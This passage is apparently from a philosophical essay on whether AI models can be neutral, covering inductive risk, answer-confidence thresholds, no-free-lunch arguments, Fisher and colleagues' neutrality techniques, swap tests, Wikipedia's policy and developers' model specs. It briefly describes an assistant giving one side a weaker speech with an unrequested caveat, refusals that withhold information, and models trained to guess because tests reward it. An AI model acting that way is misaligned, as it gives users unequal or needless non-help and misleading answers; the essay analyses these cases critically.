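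Neuman suggests that a language model might become impartial by accumulating identities, whereas Rawls sought impartiality by removing them. The model would then keep the knowledge that the veil of ignorance excludes. The idea also resembles Nagel's first step towards an objective view of minds, which is to grasp all human perspectives as perspectives, with none at the centre. For example, a landlord has to make an effort to see a rent cap as a tenant does, and may have a financial reason not to. A language model has learned from the writing of both tenants and landlords, and it can state both cases in seconds without a financial stake in either.

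Neuman offers this as a hypothesis to test. A model that sounds impartial may be ignoring people's identities and protecting the worst off, as Rawls would want, or it may be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking professionals, or using the language of fairness and inclusion that post-training rewarded. To tell these apart, he proposes that researchers ask a model to judge the same policy with no assigned identity, with various assigned identities and from behind a veil of ignorance. They could also describe invented groups called the Orins, Belans and Taves, giving each a size, an income and a level of health. If the model's decision changed only when the same groups had familiar names, the model would be responding to associations with those names and not just to the facts about who is badly off.

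Averaging would be a poor route to impartiality, because people don't write equal amounts. Suppose that tenants make up 70% of a city and 80% of them support a rent cap, while owners make up the other 30% and 20% of them support it. If $w_g$ is the weight of group $g$ and $s_g$ is its level of support, the average is

$$\sum_g w_g s_g.$$

Weighting the groups by population gives 62% support for the cap. If owners write 70% of the text about housing, weighting by text gives 38%, so the majority flips without anyone changing their mind. Neuman accepts that a training corpus is not a democratic sample. Affluent, literate and well-connected people produce and preserve more documents, and outsiders write much of what the corpus contains about marginalised groups. Developers shift the weighting further when they filter and repeat text during pretraining.

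A developer could correct the weights, but would first have to decide which weights are correct. Counting tenants and owners equally as groups gives 50% in the same city, and someone else might want to weight people by how much they stand to lose. "Reweighting a model is itself an act of political philosophy," Neuman writes. He adds that a model learns arguments and rebuttals as well as tallying opinions, so a small school of thought with a well-developed case may influence it more than a widespread hunch that few people have defended in writing.

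Even perfect weights would leave a value judgement to make. Neuman recalls a result of the economist John Harsanyi, who, like Rawls, imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be. If they have an equal chance of being anyone and want the highest expected welfare, they choose whatever gives the highest average. Rawls's choosers give priority to the worst off. Suppose three equally large groups would have welfare levels of 10, 50 and 60 under one policy, and 25, 30 and 35 under another. Harsanyi's choosers pick the first policy because its average is 40 rather than 30. Rawls's choosers pick the second because its worst-off group gets 25 rather than 10. Both procedures are impartial between people, but they reflect different values.

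Haraway had rejected this kind of solution in 1988, when she warned against wholes made by "summing and subsuming parts". Murray-Rust and colleagues reply to Neuman that any actual "everywhere" has passed through a particular corpus, set of raters, company specification and system prompt, which makes it "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". This criticism seems right about a model that blends its sources into a single verdict, but it is less damaging to one that describes many perspectives separately. Such a model still has to choose which perspectives to include and how much room to give each, as with the list of options for holiday lets. But it may describe more of them accurately than any single person could, which would be the kind of gradual improvement Nagel had in mind.

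### Two replies to the critique

One reply is that the critique applies to itself. Someone who says that an assistant's answers reflect the culture of Silicon Valley means this as a fact, which people in Silicon Valley should accept too. If the statement only expressed the critic's own culture, the developer could ignore it. Nagel similarly argued in a later book, *The Last Word*, that people who question objectivity eventually rely on it. A. W. Moore, in *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism*, broadly sympathises with the book's spirit but finds its defence of objectivity too facile.

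Harding accepts that her theory applies to itself. She describes it as a product of its time and expects more useful theories to replace it. This is consistent, because she never says that a belief's social origin disqualifies it. But critics who agree with her cannot dismiss an assistant's answer just because it reflects a particular standpoint. They have to show what is wrong with it, using evidence that people with other standpoints can check.

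The other reply is that having a standpoint doesn't make a claim false or unfair. Harding herself insists that true beliefs have social causes just as false ones do. An assistant built in California mostly from English text can still give the right date for an election in Kenya. Similarly, a judge with a home town and perhaps a religion can still give both parties a fair hearing. A model's origins don't by themselves show that it favours anyone on a given question.

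Knowing the standpoint behind an answer helps people decide where to look for mistakes. If an answer about holiday lets drew mostly on text by property owners and travel writers, a reviewer could ask neighbours who have never written about the subject what the answer leaves out. The neighbours might mention noise at night or the closure of a local school, or they might find nothing missing.

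## The argument from uncertainty and the cost of error

An assistant usually has to answer before anyone can check its reply, and sometimes it will be wrong. Some philosophers of science think the chance of error is enough to make values relevant to a judgment. They made this argument about scientists, against the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in accepting or rejecting a scientific claim.

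Defenders of the value-free ideal agree that values influence which projects scientists take up, as Johnson (2024) explains in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* They also let scientists choose between theories by the standards Thomas Kuhn listed in 1977: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these epistemic values because they are supposed to help people find the truth. The ideal excludes only other values, and only from the reasoning that leads a scientist to accept or reject a conclusion.

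*Inductive risk* (Dressel, 2022) gives two reasons for wanting to keep moral values out of scientific reasoning. Scientists who relied on their own moral values would make choices for the public that people should make for themselves. They would also risk wishful thinking, since the fact that something would be good is no evidence that it is true. Some defenders of this value-free ideal treat it as a goal that scientists can approach without reaching. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the ideal nevertheless seems to have lost support among philosophers since 2000.

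### Rudner on how much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner published the best-known objection in 1953. He wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgements. He thought it too easy to point out that scientists are imperfect or choose their topics for moral reasons.

He argues that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is partly an ethical question. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, together with the harm that error would do.

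In an example Johnson adapts from Rudner, engineers should demand more evidence that a batch of buckles is sound if the buckles are for seat belts rather than trouser belts, because a faulty seat belt can kill someone. Rudner also used the example of the Manhattan Project. Before testing an atomic bomb, its scientists had to accept that the test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Few people would have been happy for them to go ahead at 95% confidence.

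In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier steps of research, such as choosing a model and interpreting data. Suppose a pathologist examines liver tissue from rats that have eaten a pesticide, and some patches of cells might or might not be tumours. Counting the doubtful patches as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. Any later estimate from this data of how likely the pesticide is to cause cancer will depend on the pathologist's choice.

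Douglas also held that because people trust what experts say, experts have to consider the harm their mistakes could do. Johnson thinks this applies at least as strongly to machine learning, since one program can affect far more people than one scientist. She compares two uses of software that recognises human shapes. If the software switches on the lights in an office, 75% accuracy is a nuisance, but in a self-driving car the software has to be nearly perfect.

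### A threshold for answering

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the last day to register to vote. Give a right answer a score of 1, a wrong answer a cost of $c$ and declining a score of 0. If the probability of being right is $q$, the expected score from answering is

$$q - c(1-q),$$

which is above zero only when

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, $c$ is 1 and the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% confident. When $c$ is 3 the threshold is 75%, and when $c$ is 9 it is 90%.

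Suppose the assistant is 80% confident of the date. If the user is taking a quiz that deducts one point for a wrong answer, the assistant should answer. If the user plans to register on the last possible day and would lose their vote by missing it, $c$ might be 9, and the assistant should send them to the election office instead. The evidence is the same in both cases. More facts about election law could change $q$, but they wouldn't determine how much it matters if this person can't vote.

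Declining can have a cost too. Dressel counts four outcomes: a true result, an error, a truth that someone missed and an error that someone avoided. If declining costs the user $m$ whenever the answer would have been right, his formula gives a threshold of

$$\frac{c}{1+c+m}.$$

With $c$ at 9 and $m$ at 8, for instance because registration closes tonight and the office is shut, the threshold falls from 90% to 50%. So a developer that makes its assistant very cautious is still making a value judgement, that silence does little harm.

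Most people would probably agree roughly on how much harm a wrong answer about a voting deadline does and how much good a right one does, but they may not agree about a disputed policy. Suppose an assistant is 80% confident that a proposed rent cap would reduce construction, and both the tenants' union and the landlords' association accept that figure. The union thinks that wrongly telling voters this would do nine times as much harm as rightly telling them would do good, while the association thinks the harm and the good would be equal. By the union's weighting, the assistant should hold back because its confidence is below 90%, but by the association's it should state the claim, so any rule for when to make a flat statement will disappoint one of them.

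### Where the cost comes from

Developers have often trained and tested models as if mistakes did no harm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reviews ten popular tests of language models, nine of which mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine tests $c$ is 0, so guessing never has a lower expected score than declining to answer. A developer that tunes a model to do well on them rewards it for guessing, even if everyone at the company thinks false answers are harmful.

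They propose adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. This is the threshold formula turned round. A target of 50% goes with a penalty of 1, 75% with 3 and 90% with 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which looks like a slip.)

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect real harms, but that this is impractical because harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. They accept targets that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random" as long as the instructions state them. That is fine for an exam, where everyone only needs to know the rules, but someone who will act on an answer needs a target that suits their situation. They also point out that when nobody states a target, no single model is best in general unless it is always right. Rudner made a similar point about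 scientists.

A model still behaves as if it had a confidence target when nobody gives it one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. By the formula, this means treating an error as a little over three times as bad as a right answer is good. The figure is approximate because the change from abstaining to answering was gradual. OpenAI's staff may never have chosen it.

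Users might instead set the penalty for error themselves. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respond to stated penalties. It gave six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, a general test covering 57 subjects and a set of graduate-level science problems. The instructions stated the points gained for a right answer and lost for a wrong one, with zero for refusing. In the riskiest of the four main settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, which puts the threshold for answering at about 89% confidence. In the safest, a right answer earned 8 and a wrong one lost 1, so even a random guess among the four options would gain points on average.

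They also tried an extreme setting on the science problems, in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. The researchers then replaced the science problems with a choice of whether to gamble on one of four options, using 100 differently worded prompts. With the same scoring, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently reason about penalties, but they often failed to apply that reasoning when they also had a question to answer.

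Scores improved when separate prompts had the model answer, estimate its confidence, and then decide whether to submit the answer. On the science problems with a penalty of 8, the average rose from −3.47 points per question, when the prompt only stated the scoring, to −1.31. A model that refused every question would have scored 0. These models are old, and losing exam points is not real harm, but the experiment shows that a user can tell an assistant how serious a mistake would be and the assistant can still largely disregard it.

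More recently, He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. Other researchers had tried this and failed, and He, He and colleagues trace much of that failure to a routine step in the training method. For each question, the step takes the rewards for several replies, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are wrong, with a reward of $-c$, and half decline to answer, with a reward of 0. The average is $-c/2$ and the standard deviation is $c/2$, so the wrong replies end up at −1 and the refusals at +1 whatever $c$ is, and the size of the penalty for error no longer affects the training signal.

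They dropped the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets, where the penalties could otherwise make training unstable. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, their smaller model abstained on about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. That is well short of 90%, but the model clearly responded to the target. Training like this could let users choose how careful an assistant should be. But most people who ask a quick question won't state a target, so the developer still has to choose a default.

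### Replies to Rudner, tried on a chatbot

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956. On the usual reading, he held that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who act on it weigh the costs. (Jeffrey himself saw "great difficulties" in this view, as Sterkenburg (2025) notes in *Values in Machine Learning*.)

This works quite well for the voting deadline. If the assistant gives the date and says it is about 80% sure, the quiz player can use it and the careful voter can look it up. It helps with the rent cap too, since both campaigns accept the figure.

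Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply that scientists can assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting them. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and that hypothesis could also be wrong. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence isn't an act of acceptance. Johnson allows that computer programs might come closer to this than human scientists do. But putting "80%" in a reply is an act even if having that confidence isn't, and someone has to decide whether the estimate is good enough to give to users.

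Trustworthy percentages are also hard to get from an assistant. The probability a model gives to the next word isn't the probability that the finished claim is true. Kalai and colleagues reprint results from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. A reply explaining how to register might contain a dozen claims, and a percentage for each would make it unreadable. The developer would have to decide which doubts were worth a user's attention, and that depends on how much harm the mistakes would do.

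People may also treat a probability as a settled conclusion. Johnson discusses COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. She cites evidence that such scores sway rulings, even though COMPAS's makers present its score as an aid and leave the decision to the court.

Isaac Levi agreed in 1960 that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that the moral consequences of error have to set the threshold for acceptance. Someone who wants to know the truth already has to balance two aims: avoiding error and having an answer. He thought the standards of scientific inquiry could settle that balance without appeal to practical harm.

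An assistant could imitate this by using one threshold, such as 90%, for every factual claim. The developer could then treat all subjects alike without considering anyone's politics. But people who ask a chatbot about a deadline or a drug are usually deciding what to do, and they haven't agreed to the standards of a research field. A 90% threshold is needlessly strict for a quiz and far too low for a drug dose that could be dangerous. Using it for both would be a choice about how much risk users should bear. Levi's reply seems more promising for a specialised tool, such as one that checks results for researchers who already agree on how sure they need to be.

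Gregor Betz, a more recent defender of the value-free ideal, argued in 2013 that scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range instead of an exact figure. An assistant could likewise say that registration often closes some weeks before the vote and that the election office has the exact date. This is safe, but it doesn't answer the question. Dressel similarly argues that scientists can't always remove uncertainty and still produce meaningful results.

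Betz is right about many answers, however. A model that is 99.9% confident should answer for any $c$ below 999. If nobody thinks a mistake would be that bad, people can disagree about the cost and still agree that the model should answer. An assistant that has just read the deadline on the government's website may well be in this position. Rudner's argument therefore matters most when the model is moderately confident, because some plausible costs then put the threshold above its confidence and others put it below.

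Dressel takes up Rudner's claim about the perfect scientist. He imagines an agent that knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. As a Bayesian, the agent holds beliefs in degrees and updates them as evidence comes in. It chooses whatever has the highest expected benefit, giving scientific benefits a weight $T$ between 0 and 1 and all other benefits a weight of $1-T$. The agent can set $T$ to 1, so it isn't forced to use moral values.

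Dressel denies that choosing $T=1$ is a moral judgement that other people's interests don't matter, because ignoring an effect is different from bringing it about. A funding agency is allowed to ignore what a rejection does to an applicant's career, but not to damage that career deliberately. He still thinks the agent should lower $T$ when two options are equally good for science, because it would be wrong to pass up a chance to benefit others without making the science worse. Such ties may be fairly common, since the evidence often supports a range such as 30% to 40% rather than an exact probability.

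The escape works only if a scientific goal can settle the choice by itself. When someone asks an assistant about a voting deadline, neither answering nor declining advances science. The two options are tied, so by Dressel's own rule the assistant should then consider the effects on people.

All of these ways to avoid a value judgment are harder to use in a short answer to a layperson. Suppose someone with a headache asks, late at night, whether they can take a painkiller with their usual tablets, and the model is 90% sure that they can. A plain "yes" is justified only if $c$ is below 9. Answering "about 90% sure" leaves the decision to the user, but they also need to know whether the other 10% means an upset stomach or internal bleeding, and the model has to choose which dangers to mention. "Ask a pharmacist" is sound advice beyond reasonable doubt, but it may leave them in pain until morning.

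Unlike a journal article, a chatbot can ask the user questions. It could ask about the dose and any other illnesses, and the answers might make it confident enough that exactly how harmful a mistake would be no longer matters. It could also ask how much the user minds taking a risk. But it has to decide when a question is worth the delay, and what to do if the user doesn't reply. Asking therefore makes the developer's judgement about the harm of mistakes matter less often, but the developer still has to make one.

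### Underdetermination and the no-free-lunch theorems

Another of Johnson's arguments doesn't depend on the harm done by mistakes. Any finite set of data fits more than one general rule, so the data alone can't determine what a program should predict about new cases. Philosophers call this underdetermination. To learn anything, a program needs assumptions that the data don't supply, and Johnson asks whether those assumptions could be free of values. She claims that even a superhuman engineer, under no commercial pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm for real-world use, so her argument isn't about careless engineers or biased data.

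Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to answer defenders of the value-free ideal, who would say that engineers should choose their assumptions by epistemic values alone. Longino doubts that anyone can separate epistemic values cleanly from other values. For example, Kuhn's list of epistemic values includes consistency with accepted theories. If those theories have ignored women, this standard helps that neglect continue. Longino's own list includes novelty, which favours theories that break with accepted ones. In Johnson's view, choosing between the lists requires relying on social and political aims.

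Johnson illustrates the point with the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials hadn't accounted for average differences in metabolism between them. Two decades later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson thinks researchers assumed one standard body because it was simpler, and that the body was male because of men's position in society. But the example can also support the other side. Social values may explain why nobody checked earlier, but better data and ordinary standards of accuracy were enough to show that the assumption was false.

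Ravit Dotan, in 2021, tried to make the argument independent of particular social settings by using mathematics. The no-free-lunch theorems concern how well learning programs do across all possible situations. Suppose a program has seen some labelled photographs and has to say whether $n$ new ones show cats. There are $2^n$ ways the new labels could turn out. Whatever the program predicts for a given photograph, it will be right in exactly half of them,

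$$\frac{2^{n-1}}{2^n}=\frac12.$$

If all the ways of labelling the unseen cases are equally likely, no program can predict the labels better than a coin toss. Dotan concludes that accuracy can't favour one hypothesis over another until someone adds assumptions. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, can't settle the choice either, unless there is a reason to prefer them that doesn't rely on accuracy. She therefore suggests non-epistemic values as natural candidates for settling it.

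Sterkenburg, in a paper dated December 2025, replies that this argument begs the question, because treating all the possibilities as equally likely assumes a world in which past cases are no guide to new ones. A weaker theorem, which avoids that assumption, shows only that every learning program does badly in some situation. This proves that programs need assumptions, but the assumptions can simply be beliefs about the subject.

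Sterkenburg's example is a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1989. They designed their neural network on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts. They used this belief about images to make the program more accurate. Sterkenburg also considers the worry, which goes back to David Hume, that nobody can ultimately justify learning from experience. If Hume was right, moral and political values can't supply the missing justification either.

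Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that machine learning is value-free. LeCun's team, for example, judged that reading digits was worth automating, and that postcodes from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, were a good enough sample of handwriting. They also chose a measure of error that suited their training method, which would not have worked with a direct count of mistakes. Sterkenburg thinks such judgements are unavoidable in practice, but that we learn this more from looking at how people build programs than from a general argument about induction. He leaves open whether practical reasons like these belong with moral and social values. He sets inductive risk aside, though he notes that philosophers generally consider it the stronger argument.

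His reply seems right, and it limits what underdetermination can show about neutrality. An engineer who picks a network design because it runs quickly has a reason other than truth, but that reason doesn't favour tenants or landlords. Johnson makes a sharper point for language models about the loss function, the formula that scores how bad each error is. The real harm from errors varies in many ways, so somebody has to choose which differences to count. The usual pretraining penalty counts none of them. A model that gives the right digit in a drug dose a probability of 1% gets the same penalty as it would for giving 1% to the adjective that actually comes next in a film review.

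## The case for approximate and procedural neutrality

Someone can accept that every assistant depends on value judgements and still think this matters little in practice. They can start from Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", which Fisher and colleagues quote when they argue for approximating it. Raz wasn't recommending neutrality. Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, describes him as a perfectionist, someone who thinks the state should actively promote its people's good. His remark implies only that one assistant can be more neutral than another, so preferring the more neutral one needs a separate argument.

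### What comes in degrees

Raz defined neutrality in terms of help. As Iwasa quotes him, people are neutral between two parties if they help or hinder both "to an equal degree". A degree of neutrality is then a degree of equality in the help given. If $h_T$ is the help an assistant gives to supporters of a rent cap and $h_L$ the help it gives to opponents, its distance from neutrality is

$$|h_T-h_L|.$$

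Suppose reviewers score two assistants from 0 to 10 on how well they help supporters and opponents of a proposal. One gets 9 for supporters and 4 for opponents, a gap of 5. The other gets 8 and 7, a gap of 1. Neither is completely neutral, but a city council choosing between them would have good reason to care about the difference.

The number depends on what the reviewers count as help. They could measure how often the assistant agrees to a request, how well it argues or how many voters it persuades. If the second assistant has the smaller gap on all of these measures, people can agree that it is closer to neutral without agreeing on which measure matters most. If it does better on some and worse on others, they have to decide which matter more, and that decision depends on their values. So "more neutral" has a clear meaning only for some pairs of assistants.

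Dai and Xiao compare neutrality with fairness in prediction, where there is a mathematical proof that several kinds of equality can't normally hold together. Imagine a program that flags tenants who are likely to fall behind on rent. Let $p$ be the share of a group who fall behind, PPV the share of flags that are correct, FNR the share of late payers whom the program misses, and FPR the share of reliable payers whom it wrongly flags. These are linked by

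$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of the program's flags are correct and it misses 20% of late payers. If 20% of one group and 15% of the other pay late, the program wrongly flags 5% of reliable payers in the first group and about 3.5% in the second. If 40% and 10% pay late, it wrongly flags about 13% and 2%. Exact equality on all three measures is impossible in both cases, but only the second gap is large. Dai and Xiao cite work by Bell and colleagues on 18 real datasets, which found many models that met all the conflicting fairness measures once small differences were allowed.

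The comparison shows that a goal can be closely approximated even when fully achieving it is provably impossible. It doesn't show that neutrality can be approximated this way, because people disagree about what counts as helping a political side, whereas anyone can count wrong flags.

### Eight techniques and one question

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Four concern a single answer, such as a reply to "Should my city cap rents?" Three concern one system's behaviour across many users and requests, and one concerns all the systems on the market.

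The assistant could refuse to answer. A refusal is clear and gives neither campaign an argument, but the user learns nothing. Fisher and colleagues warn that refusals can also do harm, for example by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights. An assistant that refused only one side's requests would be biased overall, even though each refusal looked neutral.

A model could avoid a question about rent caps by giving related information, such as "Your city has no rent cap at present." This is more useful than a refusal, but it may confuse the user, and a bare fact can sound like advice. In Fisher and colleagues' example, a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools and hears that the current share is 30% may take this as an endorsement of 30%.

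A third technique, called reasonable pluralism, is to present all the reasonable views. The answer might set out the cases for a rent cap, for housing allowances and for doing neither. This gives the user the most information, but it makes answers long, can make weak claims look as credible as strong ones, and requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable.

The assistant could instead recommend a rent cap and say that this answer puts tenants' security above owners' freedom to set prices. The user can then discount that slant. But Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. They also note that a model asked to find the slant in its own answer may amplify it.

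A developer could have the whole system give every user the same answer, whether they live in a liberal or a conservative area. This prevents the assistant from treating people differently because of who they are, but an assistant that tells everyone to support a rent cap would also meet this standard. The standard also makes it harder to advise a user about their own lease.

Mirroring the user, by contrast, gives tenants who favour a cap more of the case for it, and landlords who oppose one more of the case against it. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality, after therapists who repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. It gives users what they want but risks hardening their opinions. It could also leave two neighbours with quite different pictures of the same proposal.

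A developer could also disclose the system's general slant. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a model's leanings separately for topics such as economic and social questions, along with likely sources of bias such as the training data and the make-up of the development team. Users could then choose a model knowing its slant, but the slant would remain. Who should decide what goes on the label is an open question.

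The last technique relies on diversity among systems. If some assistants favour rent caps and others oppose them, users can compare answers or pick the one that suits them, as they do with newspapers. Fisher and colleagues define this diversity as a variance between the models' answers above some threshold. But variance doesn't measure whether the answers are balanced around a midpoint. On a scale where 0 is the midpoint, two models at −1 and +1 have a variance of 1, and so do two models at +1 and +3, which both lean the same way. Variance also doesn't account for how many people use each model.

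Fisher and colleagues use their own judgement to rate every technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. No technique meets all five criteria. Giving everyone the same answer meets all but user agency, and each of the others meets three. Labelling answers, mirroring users and disclosing a system's slant all fail on fairness, which the researchers define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. Those three techniques may well be worth using, but it's a stretch to call them approximations of neutrality, as the proposal does.

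The techniques also conflict, since a developer can't give everyone the same answer and also give each user a different one. Dai and Xiao would keep all the conflicting measures, because each captures part of what people mean by neutrality. That makes sense for studying a model, but a developer still has to decide how the model should answer a tenant who asks about rent caps.

A developer would use different techniques for different requests. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree in which the model answers "Where can I vote?" plainly and responds to other questions with pluralism, avoidance or refusal. A fixed tree is easy to inspect, but they admit that it works less well for questions such as whether humans cause climate change, because people would answer the tree's own questions differently. They also consider letting users' preferences guide the choice, which is more flexible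 but may favour the majority.

### The same rules for every side

A developer that settles for procedural neutrality doesn't have to find the middle of a dispute. It can use a simple swap test to check whether its assistant treats every side alike, changing only the political side in a request and comparing the help the assistant gives.

Suppose a tenants' union asks an AI assistant for a 300-word speech in favour of a rent cap, and a landlords' association asks it for one against. The union gets 300 words with two statistics, ready to read out. The association gets 220 words with one statistic and a closing paragraph about families who can't afford their rent. The assistant agreed to both requests, but it did the second job less well and added an unrequested caveat. A reviewer can see this unequal treatment without having an opinion on rent caps or knowing what a perfectly neutral speech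 would look like.

Identical rules don't guarantee equal help. During the 2024 US election, some people who searched Google for where to vote for Harris got a box for finding their polling place, while the same search with "Trump" didn't produce one. Google explained that Harris is also the name of a county in Texas, and fixed the problem. The software had applied the same rule to both names, showing the box when a search seemed to mention a place. A developer who read only the rule would have approved it, but swapping the candidates' names in the search exposed the difference.

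An assistant can pass a swap test by refusing both requests or by writing two weak speeches, so passing means little unless the help is also good. Someone must also judge whether the help was equal. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded 250 prompts from Anthropic's paired test. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Anthropic counted this as a discrepancy between the graders. Such replies are the main thing a swap test should catch on a contested topic, because giving one side a polite non-answer is unequal help. The two campaigns could rate the replies themselves, which is roughly the idea behind a standard called maximum equal approval.

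### Wikipedia's policy

Wikipedia has used a procedural form of neutrality since 2001. Under its "neutral point of view" policy, editors should represent all the significant views published in reliable sources, fairly and in proportion. They should attribute opinions to the people who hold them and state undisputed facts plainly. The policy allows editors to have opinions of their own.

It doesn't require equal space either. Each view gets weight according to its prominence in reliable sources, whatever its popularity with the public or editors, so the article on the Earth needn't present the flat-Earth theory as a rival. This partly solves the problem of the list of options, because a campaigner who splits one proposal into three gains nothing if the sources treat it as one.

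The weighting rule still requires Wikipedia's editors to judge which sources are reliable. They debate this on public pages and keep a list of verdicts on sources that come up often. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and later became one of its critics, argues that those verdicts favour the left. If he is right, the articles would lean left even if every editor followed the weighting rule perfectly.

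Even so, the policy gives people who disagree something specific to argue about. An editor who finds that an article on rent control omits a common argument can add it with a source, without knowing what a completely neutral article would say. Others can see the change in the page's history and dispute it. An assistant can follow the same rule about weight, but it writes a new answer for each user, and usually nobody else sees that answer or can correct it.

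### What developers have written

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contains a rule much like Wikipedia's. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to give the strongest arguments for each position and to divide attention by "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can give different results. If 70% of residents support a rent cap but 30% of the published evidence favours one, the case for the cap could get anything from 30% to 70% of the answer, depending on how much each measure counts.

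The same version forbids the assistant from steering users towards its own agenda. It lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as a possible form of steering, whereas Fisher and colleagues list refusal as a way of approximating neutrality. The assistant should generally give context and take no stance on whether euthanasia should be legal, but if asked whether slavery should be legal, it should say clearly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that the principle may be controversial, because the assistant may stay neutral on things that some people consider immoral.

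Users can also ask for only one side of an issue, such as an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. In a separate project on ranking replies by how well they follow the Spec, OpenAI conceded that its rule about serving requests from any point on the opinion spectrum "could be interpreted in many different ways". Under the Spec, models should also treat people equally, so a proof that earns Mike 5 out of 5 should earn Maria the same.

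OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that only explicit instructions can override. It also promises that the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI's later *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganises the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user prefers. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, OpenAI allows mirroring only on request.

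Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. This matters for a procedural approach because two people can endorse the same rule about objectivity and apply it differently to a dispute unlike any of the examples.

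Anthropic calls its constitution for Claude the final authority on its vision for the model, and gives it a central role in training. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should by default offer balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Fortune (2025) reports that an earlier company blog post on "political even-handedness" described the goal as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement.

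Equal depth and proportional attention can conflict. If one resident in ten wants the city to buy out its private landlords, a proportional overview might mention the idea in a sentence, while an overview with equal depth would give it as much room as any other proposal. The conflict mostly disappears if the two standards apply to different requests. A model can cover views in proportion to their support when a user wants an overview of the debate, and give equally thorough help when two users each want a speech for their own side.

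Both companies say their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the documents are evidence of the developers' aims, not of how the models behave for users.

### Objections and replies

Critics often object that fair procedures pass on existing inequalities. If the landlords' association can pay for ten housing studies and the tenants' union for one, a rule that weights views by how many published sources support them will favour the landlords, however carefully the assistant applies it.

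A defender can reply that neutrality was never meant to cover all of fairness. Raz himself held that acting neutrally is sometimes unfair. Correcting for the studies would also require the developer to decide which inequalities between the campaigns are unjust, and by how much, and to build that judgment into answers for millions of people. This defence seems reasonable when the inequality comes from outside the model, but it is much weaker when the model is the source. If an assistant writes better speeches for tenants because it learned from more of their writing, the developer can hardly blame outside circumstances for the gap, and a swap test that reveals it gives the developer a reason to train the model further.

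Someone also has to choose which cases are alike. Fisher and colleagues suggest that an assistant asked how it feels about Trump should express a similar sentiment when asked about Obama. A user who thinks one was a far worse president will reject the pair and see equal warmth as favouring the worse one. The speeches on rent caps make a better pair, since both sides can accept that they are asking for the same service.

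Courts also have to judge whether two cases are alike when they decide whether an earlier one is a precedent. They do this case by case and publish their reasons. OpenAI likens its Model Spec partly to a constitution and partly to case law. A developer could publish the pairs it uses in a swap test and let each side nominate some. It would still have to judge which pairs are alike, but people disadvantaged by its judgement could see it and object. A swap test is of little use where the sides can't agree on any pairs.

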